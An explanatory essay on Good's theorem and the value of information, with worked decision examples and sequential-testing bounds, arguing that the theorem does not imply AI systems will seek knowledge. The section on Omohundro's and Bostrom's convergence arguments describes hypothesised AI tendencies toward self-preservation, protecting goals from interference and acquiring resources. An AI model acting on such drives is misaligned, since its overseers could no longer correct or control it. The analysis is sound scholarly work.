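# Why the non-negative value of free information does not imply a drive to acquire knowledge

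## The theorem about free information and the claim that agents will seek knowledge

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know how things will turn out. In this field, the value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that, under certain conditions, the value of free information is never negative, so an agent never expects to do worse by looking at it.

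A much stronger claim appears in writing about advanced artificial intelligence: an AI system with almost any goal will work to acquire knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost anything. Good's proof of the first claim does not establish the second, although the two are easy to confuse. A gain that cannot be negative may still be zero, or too small to be worth the effort, and the proof does not determine how much an agent should spend on information.

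### Choosing with and without information

Decision theorists describe an agent with two sets of numbers. Its credences, or subjective probabilities, measure how confident it is in each possible state of the world, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Its utilities measure how good it considers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities the act would have in each state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

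*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives a simple example. You know that the weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and you give each a probability of one third. Staying indoors is worth 8 units of utility whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. The expected utility of going out is (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7, which is less than 8, so you stay in.

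Now suppose that someone who has just come inside will tell you for free whether it is raining. The standard rule for changing credences in light of evidence is conditioning, which gives probability zero to every state the evidence excludes and scales up the rest proportionally so that they sum to 1. If the answer is "no rain", sunny and windy each get probability one half, and going out is worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10. This is more than the 8 you get by staying in, so you go out. If the answer is "rain", you stay in and get 8. You think the first answer is twice as likely as the second, so the expected utility of asking and then choosing is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.33. Without asking it was 8, so the information is worth about 1.33.

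In general, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing without learning it, before subtracting anything the agent gives up to learn it.

The gain is only an expected one, and true evidence can leave you worse off. If the weather happens to be windy, the true answer "no rain" leads you to go out for 6 units when you would have had 8 at home. Pettigrew uses the example to make this point because people who first meet Good's theorem tend to find it obvious, on the assumption that true evidence can only help. Good proved that, by the agent's own probabilities, the expected loss from being misled never exceeds the expected gain from being helped.

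### What Good proved

Good was answering a puzzle about probability that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the puzzle. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything else known about the race as well. The theory Ayer was attacking holds that each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so he asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good replied that an agent who chooses using the larger body of evidence expects to do at least as well as with the smaller one.

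Suppose an agent must choose one act from a fixed list and can make a free observation before choosing. The expected utility of observing and then choosing is at least as great as that of choosing immediately.

The proof takes a few lines. Write P(e) for the probability that the observation will have result e, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of act a after the agent has conditioned on e. An agent that chooses now has to settle on a single act, whatever the result would have been, so the most it can expect is

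maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a, e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and can expect

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a, e)

The act that the agent would choose without looking is still available after any result e, so the best available act has at least as high an expected utility given e. Each term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for the act chosen without looking, so the whole sum is at least as large as the expected utility of choosing without looking.

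The same reasoning gives the condition for a real gain. The second quantity is strictly larger exactly when the agent gives some probability above zero to a result after which the act it would have chosen anyway is no longer among the best. (Torsell puts this a little too generously, with a strict gain whenever the set of best acts differs from one result to another. Two sets can differ and still share a member. If one result leaves two acts tied and the other result favours one of the pair, the agent can take that one without looking and lose nothing.)

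If the value of staying indoors in the weather example rises from 8 to 11, the question about rain becomes worthless. You would stay in without asking, and you would stay in whatever the answer, since going out is worth only 10 even if it doesn't rain. The answer would still teach you something and change your credences about the weather a good deal, but it wouldn't change what you do.

*The Value of Knowledge*, an essay by the philosopher Skyrms, illustrates this with a graph. Suppose the observation has two possible results. The horizontal axis shows the probability of one of them, and the height of the curve is the expected utility of the best act at that probability. The curve consists of straight pieces, one for each act that is best at some probability, and it sags in the middle, where an unsure agent has to settle for an act that suits neither result perfectly. A straight line between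 the two ends of the curve gives the expected utility of learning the result before acting. The vertical distance between the line and the curve is the value of the information. It falls to zero at either end, where the agent is already sure of the result, and it is zero everywhere if one act is best at both ends.

According to Pettigrew's summary of the theorem, taking free evidence is always rationally permissible, and it is required when the agent thinks the evidence might show that another option is better than its present choice. So an agent that declines free evidence with no bearing on its choice is not being irrational. The theorem concerns gathering more evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using the evidence one already has. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and is worth making provided that the cost is negligible.

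The result was not entirely new. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for decades. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a closely related argument in 1931, as Torsell shows, and Leonard Savage proved another version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the agent will condition on what it learns and then choose the best act, and that it is sure beforehand that it will do both. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has no reason to observe anything. The theorem also assumes that observing does not change the payoffs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film that breaks this condition, in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it,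 which uses it up. Finally, the agent must value knowledge only as a means, with no preference for knowing or not knowing things for its own sake, and nobody else may react to what the agent knows.

All this assumes ordinary expected utility theory. Some rival theories allow agents to dislike risk, or betting at unknown odds, more than the ordinary theory permits. Pettigrew shows that such agents will sometimes pay to avoid free evidence.

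Even an ordinary agent can have good reason to decline free information. Schwarz gives an example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. Before choosing, you may read a free plot summary of the novel that reveals who the villain is. If you read it, you would then prefer the biography, but you would enjoy that less than the unspoiled novel. It is therefore rational to skip the summary.

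Schwarz counts this case against the theorem. A defender can answer that the theorem doesn't apply, because the plot summary makes one of the two options worse and so breaks the premise about payoffs. This answer fits a stricter definition of free information, as evidence that costs nothing to obtain, store or use, and whose acquisition does not itself change the payoffs. By that definition the summary isn't free, even though it has no price. On either view, we can't infer that a rational agent will take information just because it costs nothing.

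Spoiled novels matter little to the claim about AI, though. Even if every premise holds, the theorem shows only that the value of free information is at least zero.

### The claim about AI systems

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave an influential early statement of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In his account, goal-seeking systems will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then try to act as rational economic agents, protect their goals and themselves from interference, and acquire resources.

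Omohundro set out the reasoning in a short lecture in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or speeds up its own learning, performs better from then on, but a careless change that alters its goals could do harm for just as long. The system therefore has reason to understand itself in detail before it modifies anything. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he says that "virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself very carefully".

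This claim is narrower than the one about knowledge in general, because it concerns only self-knowledge wanted for self-modification. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources that serve almost all goals, and leaves out information about the world. He argues that self-knowledge is valuable because an improvement benefits the system for the rest of its future, so a system with little future, or little left to improve, would have less reason to study itself. This argument does not depend on Good's theorem. He also briefly acknowledges that resources are limited, saying that a system that examines its own structure will have an incentive to remove every irrationality it finds there if that does not take too many resources.

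In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the broader idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal, so many different agents will pursue them. He argues for it informally; mathematical treatments came later. He discusses five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Knowledge falls under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, which makes it more likely to reach its goals, whatever they are, so one would expect many types of agent to want to reason better. Bostrom then extends the argument to information: "For similar reasons, agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information."

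The theorem appears in a footnote to that sentence, where Bostrom defines the value of information in the usual way. He notes that this value is therefore never negative, and that it is zero if the information will never affect any decision the agent makes. He also mentions two idealisations that often fail in the real world: that knowledge has no value for its own sake, and that agents are not transparent to one another. The sentence and its footnote commit him to fairly little, because he writes "many kinds" rather than "all kinds", and an agent can value a thing without being willing to give up much for it.

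In the main text, Bostrom goes further and sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that are of no use to it. He illustrates this with the Dutch book, a set of bets that a clever bookmaker can offer an agent whose credences break the rules of probability. Each bet looks favourable to the agent, but together they guarantee it a loss. Omohundro argues that, because others might exploit it, a self-improving system has reason to consider all its possible vulnerabilities, including those that no one yet exploits. Bostrom points out that an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving some incoherence in place, and saves the effort of removing it. Bostrom's answer seems better on the theory that both men start from, because a possible exploiter matters in proportion to how likely it is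 to turn up and how much it could take. Omohundro concedes part of this in his proviso about expense.

The same goes for knowledge that has some use but takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep. An agent may prefer to have less of it, and one with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it now has less need. An agent might also have a final goal that involves being ignorant of certain facts, or might do better in its dealings with others by not knowing them. Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special situation, when it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

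Bostrom also objects to the word "drive". He grants that it is short and evocative, but it suggests that an instrumental aim affects an AI system the way a psychological urge affects a person, who can occasionally resist it through willpower. People would not normally be said to have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing serves the goals of nearly everyone in a modern society by averting trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

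He is right about the connotation, and it can be dropped. A drive to acquire knowledge is then a disposition to give up substantial time, effort or other resources for knowledge, across many goals and situations, and to keep doing so. One can look for this pattern of behaviour in any agent. Someone who walks five miles to a weather station every morning, whatever the plans for the day, very likely has such a drive, while someone who glances at a thermometer by the front door on the way out does not. Filing a tax return does not fit the pattern, because people do it with as little effort and expense as they can and stop when it is done.

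An agent could satisfy every premise of Good's theorem and have no drive to acquire knowledge. In the version of the weather example where staying in is worth 11, a perfectly rational agent will give up nothing to learn whether it is raining. Deriving such a drive from the theorem requires answering four questions that Good's proof leaves open.

Information has a value above zero only if some result that the agent thinks possible would change what it does. Even then, the value may be small. In the original example, the news about rain was worth 1.33 units, less than the 2 units you lose if you go out into the wind because of it. The value may also be less than what you give up to get the information. If finding out about the rain meant a climb to the roof that lost you 2 units, you would do better to stay in and not ask. Nor does the value necessarily last. Once the afternoon is over, a report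 of its weather is no use to you, and you would keep seeking weather reports only if you had other afternoons to plan.

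## How the pending decision limits what information is worth

An agent has to choose between two acts, Go and Stay. Going pays 100 units of utility if conditions are good and −50 if they are bad, and staying pays 0 in either case. The agent gives good conditions a probability of 0.4, so the expected utility of going is

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10

This is better than 0, so the agent goes. It thinks a loss of 50 is more likely than a gain of 100, but the gain is twice as large.

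### What evidence adds

Suppose the agent could find out for certain, and for free, whether conditions are good. It would go in good conditions and stay in bad ones, and before finding out it would expect

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

Without the information it expected 10, so the information adds 30. That 30 is the value of perfect information, meaning the value of learning the true state of the world before choosing.

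Most real evidence is less reliable. Take a test that returns either "pass" or "fail" and is right 80% of the time: it returns a pass with probability 0.8 in good conditions and a fail with probability 0.8 in bad ones. The probability of a pass is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After a pass, the agent's credence in good conditions rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and going is worth about 59. After a fail, its credence drops to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. Going is then worth about −29, so the agent stays and gets 0. Before the test it expects

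0.44 × 59.1 + 0.56 × 0 = 26

so the test adds 16. You can get the same figure by counting only the cases in which the test changes what the agent does. With probability 0.48 conditions are bad and the test returns a fail, which saves the agent 50. With probability 0.08 conditions are good and the test wrongly returns a fail, which costs it 100. The net gain is 24 − 8 = 16.

A test that is right only 55% of the time does not raise the agent's expected payoff. A pass raises the agent's credence to about 0.45 and a fail lowers it to about 0.35, where going is still worth about 3. The agent therefore goes whatever the result and still expects 10. If it stayed home after every fail, it would expect only 0.22 × 100 − 0.27 × 50 = 8.5. Like the answer about rain when staying in was worth 11, the result is informative but has no instrumental value, a possibility that *Information and Learning in Economic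 Theory* (2022) also notes.

The two tests differ in value because only the 80% test can change the agent's decision. Going and staying are equally good when the agent's credence in good conditions is 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. The agent starts at odds of 2 to 3, so it will stay home after a fail only if the fail divides those odds by more than 4/3. A fail on the 80% test divides them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, but a fail on the 55% test divides them by only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A test therefore needs to be right more than 4/7 of the time, about 57%, to be worth anything. The first seven or so points of accuracy above a coin toss add no value, and each point after that adds 0.7 units, up to 30 for a test that is always right.

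### The most that any evidence can be worth

No evidence about conditions can be worth more than 30 to this agent. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, derive this limit from opportunity loss, which is how much less an act pays than the best act would have paid in the actual state. Going has an opportunity loss of 0 in good conditions and 50 in bad ones, so its expected opportunity loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30. Staying has an expected opportunity loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. The act with the lowest expected opportunity loss is always the act with the highest expected utility.

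The act that looks best now has an expected opportunity loss of 30, which equals the value of perfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the two are always equal. An agent that knows the state can take the best act in it, so perfect information removes all of the expected loss. Imperfect evidence removes part of it. With the 80% test, the agent still goes in bad conditions with probability 0.12, losing 50, and stays in good conditions with probability 0.08, losing 100. That leaves an expected loss of 6 + 8 = 14, so the test is worth 30 − 14 = 16. Since opportunity loss can't be negative, no evidence can be worth more than 30.

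In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained the same idea with a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before you choose. No survey, expert or experiment about that quantity is worth more than the clairvoyant's answer.

The cap applies to the value the agent expects before it looks. Raiffa and Schlaifer also define the value of learning one particular state. For the agent that was about to go, learning that conditions are bad is worth 50, and learning that they are good is worth 0, because it would have gone anyway. A discovery can therefore be worth more than the cap. When the agent decides whether to look, it doesn't know what it will learn, so it has to use the average, 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

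The cap depends on the stakes, meaning how much utility the agent would lose by choosing the wrong act. Here it would lose 50 by wrongly going and 100 by wrongly staying. If every payoff were divided by 1,000, perfect information would be worth 0.03 and the 80% test 0.016, although the agent would learn just as much from the test. An argument that agents will work hard for knowledge therefore needs a premise about stakes, because an agent has very little to gain from an investigation that serves only a decision of very little importance.

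### How much the agent learns and how much it gains

Information theory measures how much a piece of evidence changes an agent's credences, whether or not anyone has a use for it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change from a single result. It is the average, weighted by the new credences, of the logarithm of each state's new credence divided by its old one, and it is zero if the result changes nothing. Averaging the divergence over the possible results gives the mutual information between the evidence and the state. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and one bit is what you learn by seeing how a fair coin landed. In the example, perfect information amounts to 0.673 nats, the 80% test to 0.186 and the 55% test to 0.0048.

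Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves a bound that connects this quantity to the value of information. His subject is algorithms that spend computing time finding things out before they return an answer, but the result holds for any observation made before a single choice:

value of information ≤ payoff range × √(mutual information / 2)

The payoff range is the gap between the best and worst payoffs on offer, here 150, and mutual information is in nats. (Tuisov states the bound in terms of the maximum loss. If one measures loss as the shortfall from the highest payoff, the maximum loss is the payoff range.)

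The proof relies on the fact that a small change in credences can make only a small difference to the expected loss of any act, and hence of the best one. Tuisov measures the change in credences by total variation, the largest shift in the probability of any event. The change in expected loss is at most the maximum loss multiplied by the total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, total variation is never more than the square root of half the divergence. The proof then averages over the possible results of the observation. The average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average, and the average divergence is the mutual information.

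For the 55% test the bound is 150 × √(0.0048/2), or about 7.4, so the agent could tell that the test was worth little without working out how to act on each result. For the 80% test the bound is about 46, which doesn't help because the cap is already 30. Measuring loss as opportunity loss, whose maximum here is 100, lowers the two bounds to about 4.9 and 30.5. The bound is therefore useful mainly for weak evidence. Above 2 nats it exceeds the payoff range and rules nothing out.

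*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes a tighter limit, which is the highest expected utility achievable with evidence that carries no more than a given amount of mutual information. In the Go/Stay decision, 0.186 nats allows a gain of at most about 16.6. The 80% test carries that much information and yields a gain of 16, which is close to the limit.

Both results set an upper limit on the value of evidence, but neither guarantees that it has any. For example, an alarm that never sounds in good conditions and sounds 1.5% of the time in bad ones provides about 0.0046 nats, slightly less than the 55% test. The alarm sounds with probability 0.009, and when it does, the agent knows that conditions are bad and stays at home, which saves it 50 units. The alarm is therefore worth 0.45 units, while the 55% test is worth 0. The alarm is worth more because most of its information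 comes from rare results that are strong enough to change the agent's choice.

Ranking observations by how much information they provide can misjudge their relative value by an arbitrarily large factor. Tuisov proves this with an agent that has to make two guesses. To illustrate his construction with numbers, suppose the agent loses 1 unit if it guesses wrong about a fair coin and 500 units if it guesses wrong about an event with probability 0.1. Seeing the coin provides a full bit and prevents an average loss of half a unit. Finding out about the event provides only 0.47 bits, because the agent was already fairly sure it would not happen, but prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50 units. An agent that always sought the most information would look at the coin and forgo a hundred times as much value.

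A great deal of information can also be worth nothing. Suppose going yields a whole number of units from 1 to 1,024, each equally likely, and staying still yields 0. Learning the exact payoff, which is the quantity the agent cares about, provides 10 bits, about 37 times as much as the 80% test, and may change the agent's estimate by hundreds of units. But the agent goes in every case, so the information has no value to it.

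Values of exactly zero are partly an artefact of giving the agent so few acts to choose from. An agent that has to guess a number, and loses the square of its error, should guess the number's expected value given its evidence, so any evidence that moves this expected value also changes the guess. Tuisov describes a decision in which the agent has to state a probability for each possible answer, and loses minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The value of evidence is then exactly its mutual information with the answer, which is zero only if the evidence has no bearing on the answer.

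Small adjustments to a choice tend to bring small gains, though. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) covers the case in which the expected utility of the best act varies smoothly with the agent's credences. The value of information is then essentially quadratic in how far the evidence is expected to move those credences, so evidence that moves them half as far is worth about a quarter as much. When the agent has finer choices, much of the information that was worth nothing becomes worth a little, but still no more than perfect information.

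### When the value falls to zero

According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, the value of information depends on the information itself, what the agent already believes, and the decision the agent faces. Any of these can reduce the value to zero.

The simplest case is irrelevant evidence. If every result is just as likely in good conditions as in bad ones, the agent's credence stays at 0.4 whatever it sees. For example, a record of a million fair coin tosses contains a million bits, but none of them help the agent decide whether to go.

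As Skyrms's graph illustrated, even perfectly relevant evidence is worthless if one act is best in every state. An agent can get into this position by gaining options. Suppose it can now go with a full refund of any loss, so it receives 100 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones. Going with the refund is never worse than going without it or staying, so the value of perfect information drops from 30 to 0. If the arrangement is less generous and yields 90 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones, the agent expects 33 without information. Perfect information would raise this to 40, so it is worth 7.

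A larger choice of acts can thus make knowledge less valuable. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites Hilton's 1981 proof that adding acts may raise or lower the value of information. An agent that can do more gains more from knowledge if its new abilities include acts that succeed only when aimed correctly, but not if they let it hedge or recover from mistakes.

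Information also loses its value once the agent has acted and can't undo it. Once Bostrom's sea squirt has attached itself to a rock, it has no use for a comparison of rocks. An agent that has set out and can't turn back has only one option left, so it will do the same thing whatever it learns about conditions. The information might still matter to another choice, in which case the agent can count its value for that choice too, as in the paired decisions of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026).

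The agent can often turn back at a loss. Suppose it has set out, still thinks good conditions have a probability of 0.4, and would lose 20 by returning. If it learned that conditions were bad, it would turn back and lose 20 instead of 50, so perfect information is now worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The 80% test is worth 4.8, less than a third of its value before the agent left. If turning back means losing 50 or more, both the test and perfect information are worth nothing. Information about a choice is usually worth most before the agent commits, and its value shrinks as the loss from reversing the choice grows.

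Finally, information may be worth little because the agent is already confident. If its credence in good conditions is 0.9 instead of 0.4, with the original payoffs, going is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and perfect information is worth only 0.1 × 50 = 5. The 80% test is worth nothing. A fail lowers the agent's credence considerably, to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, but going is still worth about 54. To keep the agent at home, a fail would have to divide its odds of 9 to 1 by more than 18, so the test would have to be right more than about 94.7% of the time. Even a test that is right 95% of the time is worth only 0.25.

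| Credence in good conditions | Best act now | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test | Value of the 55% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | Either | 33.3 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | Go | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Go | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Go | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at a credence of 1/3, where the agent is indifferent between going and staying, and less at 1/2, where the agent is most uncertain about conditions. Bickel credits Gould with showing in 1974 that greater uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable. The table shows that weak evidence loses value faster than strong evidence as the agent's credence moves away from 1/3. The 80% test is worth 60% as much as perfect information at a credence of 1/3, 40% as much at 1/2 and nothing at 0.9.

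Bickel proves a version of this for choices between a certain payoff and an uncertain one that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). In these choices, imperfect information is worth the largest share of the value of perfect information when the agent is indifferent between the two options. His example is an oil company that expects a profit of $10 million from a well, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and gets nothing if it doesn't drill. The results of a seismic survey would have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Bickel reports that students and practitioners are persuaded by the mistaken argument that the survey is half as good as perfect information and so worth half as much.

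It is right only if the company is indifferent about drilling. For a risk-neutral company, his formulas put perfect information at about $4 million and the survey at about $0.8 million, or a fifth as much. A survey with a correlation 25% higher would be worth about 80% more. If the company instead expected a profit of $60 million from the well, with the same standard deviation, perfect information would be worth about $7,600 and the original survey less than a cent. The survey's value would be zero for practical purposes, but not exactly zero, because a normally distributed result can in principle be bad enough to stop the drilling.

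All these values are calculated from the agent's own credences, which may be badly wrong. If an agent is 90% confident that conditions are good when the evidence supports only 40%, it will value the 80% test at nothing, whereas with a credence of 40% it would value the test at 16. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent less inclined to look for the evidence that would correct it, even when the agent maximises expected utility. To predict how much information an agent will seek, we need to know what it believes as well as what it wants.

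### Settled choices

An agent's choice is settled when no result it could still obtain would change that choice. The agent may still be very unsure how things will turn out. The original agent, with a credence of 0.4 and access only to one run of the 55% test, will go whatever the result, even though it thinks it will probably lose 50. The test is of no use to it, but it would gladly learn more if better evidence were available.

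Whether a choice is settled therefore depends on all the evidence the agent could gather, taken together. At a credence of 0.9, one run of the 80% test is worth nothing. If each run errs independently of the others, two runs are also worth nothing, because after two fails the agent's credence is 0.36 and it still goes. After three fails its credence would be about 0.12 and it would stay, so three free runs are together worth 0.1 × 0.512 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.008 × 100 = 1.84 units.

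Tuisov warns of the same thing in search algorithms. A rule that values each step as if it were the last can assign zero value to a step that is useful only because it makes later steps worthwhile. So an agent that judged each run of the test separately would conclude that its choice was settled and stop too early. If each run had a price, an agent that looked further ahead might have to pay for two results that could not change its choice before getting a third that could.

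## What changes when information has a price

One run of the 80% test adds 16 units to what the Go/Stay agent expects. If the run costs 20 units, the agent expects to lose 4 overall, so it should choose Go without testing. The net value of information is its value minus everything the agent gives up to get it and use it. Good's theorem shows that the value before costs is never below zero, but the net value can be negative. For a useless test, it is minus the price. Whether an agent has reason to pay for knowledge depends on this net value.

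### What the agent gives up

Getting evidence takes money, materials or effort, but the agent may lose more by delaying its choice, since it goes without whatever that choice would have brought while it investigates. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, counts both the trouble of visiting each shop and the lost use of the item in the meantime as costs of shopping around.

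The agent then has to store and process what it has learned. Bostrom applies this even to an agent's own goals. If keeping some part of its utility function takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that this part will ever affect a choice, the agent has a reason to delete it.

Gathering information can also be dangerous. Weitzman notes that his model can include a chance that investigating something causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and wipes out the rewards. The possibility that exploring will destroy the explorer matters a great deal for ideal learning agents. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent agent that is unsure of its own stability and so avoids developing technologies that could threaten it.

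Finally, acquiring information uses resources that the agent could have used for something else. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible by midnight loses production for every minute it spends studying metallurgy, even if the textbooks are free. For some AI systems, though, acquiring information may take almost no resources.

### How many tests to buy

Suppose the Go/Stay agent can run the 80% test as often as it likes, at a fixed price per run, and each run errs independently of the others. A pass multiplies the agent's odds by 4 and a fail divides them by 4, so a pass and a fail cancel out, and only the difference between the number of passes and the number of fails matters.

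| Results so far | Credence in good conditions | Best act now | Expected payoff of that act | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes lead by 3 | 0.977 | Go | 96.6 | 1.1 |
| Passes lead by 2 | 0.914 | Go | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| Passes lead by 1 | 0.727 | Go | 59.1 | 13.6 |
| Level | 0.4 | Go | 10 | 30 |
| Fails lead by 1 | 0.143 | Stay | 0 | 14.3 |
| Fails lead by 2 | 0.04 | Stay | 0 | 4.0 |
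| Fails lead by 3 | 0.010 | Stay | 0 | 1.0 |

At a price of 20, the agent buys no tests. After one result, even perfect information would be worth only 13.6 or 14.3, so the agent would never buy a second test. The first test would therefore have to be worth its price on its own, and it is worth only 16.

At a price of 8, the agent buys one test and acts on the result. Testing once and then choosing has an expected value of 26 before the price and 18 after it, compared with 10 for going untested. If the test returns a pass, a second test has a 7/11 chance of putting passes two ahead, and otherwise makes passes and fails equal again, a position worth 18. Buying the second test is therefore worth 7/11 × 87.1 + 4/11 × 18 − 8 = 54, less than the 59.1 the agent expects from going at once. If the first test returns a fail, buying a second is worth 2/7 × 18 − 8, or about −2.9, while staying is worth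 0. Once passes or fails lead by two or more, even perfect information is worth less than 8, so the agent stops.

These comparisons also cover longer plans because, in problems of this kind, if no single departure from a rule improves on it, whatever the results so far, then no series of departures does either.

At a price of 3 per test, the agent keeps testing until one kind of result leads the other by two. Under this rule, its expected payoff is 27.1 when passes and fails are level, 62.3 when passes lead by one and 4.7 when fails lead by one, which is more in each case than it would get by acting immediately. One more test would reduce the expected payoff from 87.1 to 84.9 when passes lead by two, and from 0 to −1.9 when fails lead by two. On average, the agent runs 2.9 tests and spends 8.8 units. It makes the right choice with probability 16/17, so the tests are worth 25.9 before costs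 and 17.1 after.

At a price of 5, the agent goes without further testing after a pass, but tests again after a fail. One more test couldn't change its choice after a pass, because even a fail would only return it to its original credence of 0.4, at which it still goes. After a fail, however, a pass on the next test would change its choice from staying to going.

An agent that treated every test as its last would do worse at a price of 3. After a first pass, the next test taken alone is worth nothing, and after a first fail it is worth 2.86, slightly less than its price. The agent would therefore stop after one test, with a net gain of 13 instead of 17.1. Hay, Russell and colleagues prove in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that such a short-sighted agent never continues when it should stop, though it often stops too early.

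They also prove that the expected number of tests is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the price of a test, so the Go/Stay agent never expects to spend more than 30 units on testing, however cheap the tests are. If it did, it would do better to act at once.

The limit applies to the average, so an unlucky agent can exceed it. Whenever passes and fails are equal in number, the agent is in the same position as at the start and should go on testing, however much it has already spent. At a price of 3, about one agent in 300 will still have equal passes and fails after ten tests. It will have spent 30 units and will be right to buy more. An observer who saw only that agent might well think it was obsessed with testing.

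### Wald's rule and the size of the stakes

Stopping at a fixed lead is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio reaches an upper or lower limit, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance. For the Go/Stay agent at a price of 3, the limits are 16 and 1/16.

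The limits depend on the loss from a mistake and the cost of each observation. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analyse the general problem, in which an agent can stop and act at any stage or keep sampling. They solve it explicitly for two acts and a total cost proportional to the number of observations, as in the Go/Stay problem.

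In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) considers a scientist who is initially undecided about a proposition and would lose as much by wrongly accepting it as by wrongly rejecting it. If this loss is at most 13 times the price of an observation, the scientist should make no more than one observation, however reliable the observations are. If it is at most 100 times the price, the scientist should never wait for one side to lead by more than four observations.

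For tests that are right 80% of the time, Heesen's formulas imply that the stakes must be about four times as large to justify extending the lead by one. Even if a mistake would cost a million times as much as a test, the scientist should stop at a lead of ten, which takes about 17 tests on average. High stakes therefore don't by themselves justify a long investigation if good evidence is available. With tests that are right only 55% of the time, however, the same stakes would justify about 490 tests.

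Heesen concludes that only the most important propositions are worth investigating at length, and that for others it is often best to collect a single piece of evidence or simply guess. His model assumes that observations are independent and have a constant price, and that the agent has only one proposition to settle. An agent with many propositions might test for much longer in total, even if it tested each one only briefly.

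### Choosing where to look

The Go/Stay agent has only one test available. Often an agent must also decide which of several things to investigate. Weitzman solved one version of this problem, in which a searcher he calls Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown value x and costs a known amount to open. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best prize.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z, which (if there is no delay in seeing the contents) is the solution of

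E[max(x − z, 0)] = cost of opening

The left-hand side is the average amount by which the prize in the box exceeds z, counting zero when it falls short. If Pandora already held a prize worth z, her average gain from opening this box and then stopping would equal the cost of opening it. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

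Weitzman illustrates the rule with a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. Technology alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Technology omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The company will use at most one of them. Leaving aside the time that development takes, the reservation values are

alpha: 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, so z = 70

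omega: 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, so z = 140

The company should start with omega, even though omega alone has an expected net return of only 28, compared with 62.5 for alpha. If omega succeeds, the saving of 240 exceeds alpha's reservation value of 70, so the company never develops alpha. If omega fails, it develops alpha. This plan has an expected net return of 78. If the company started with alpha, it would always go on to develop omega, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's reservation value of 140, and its expected net return would be only 75.

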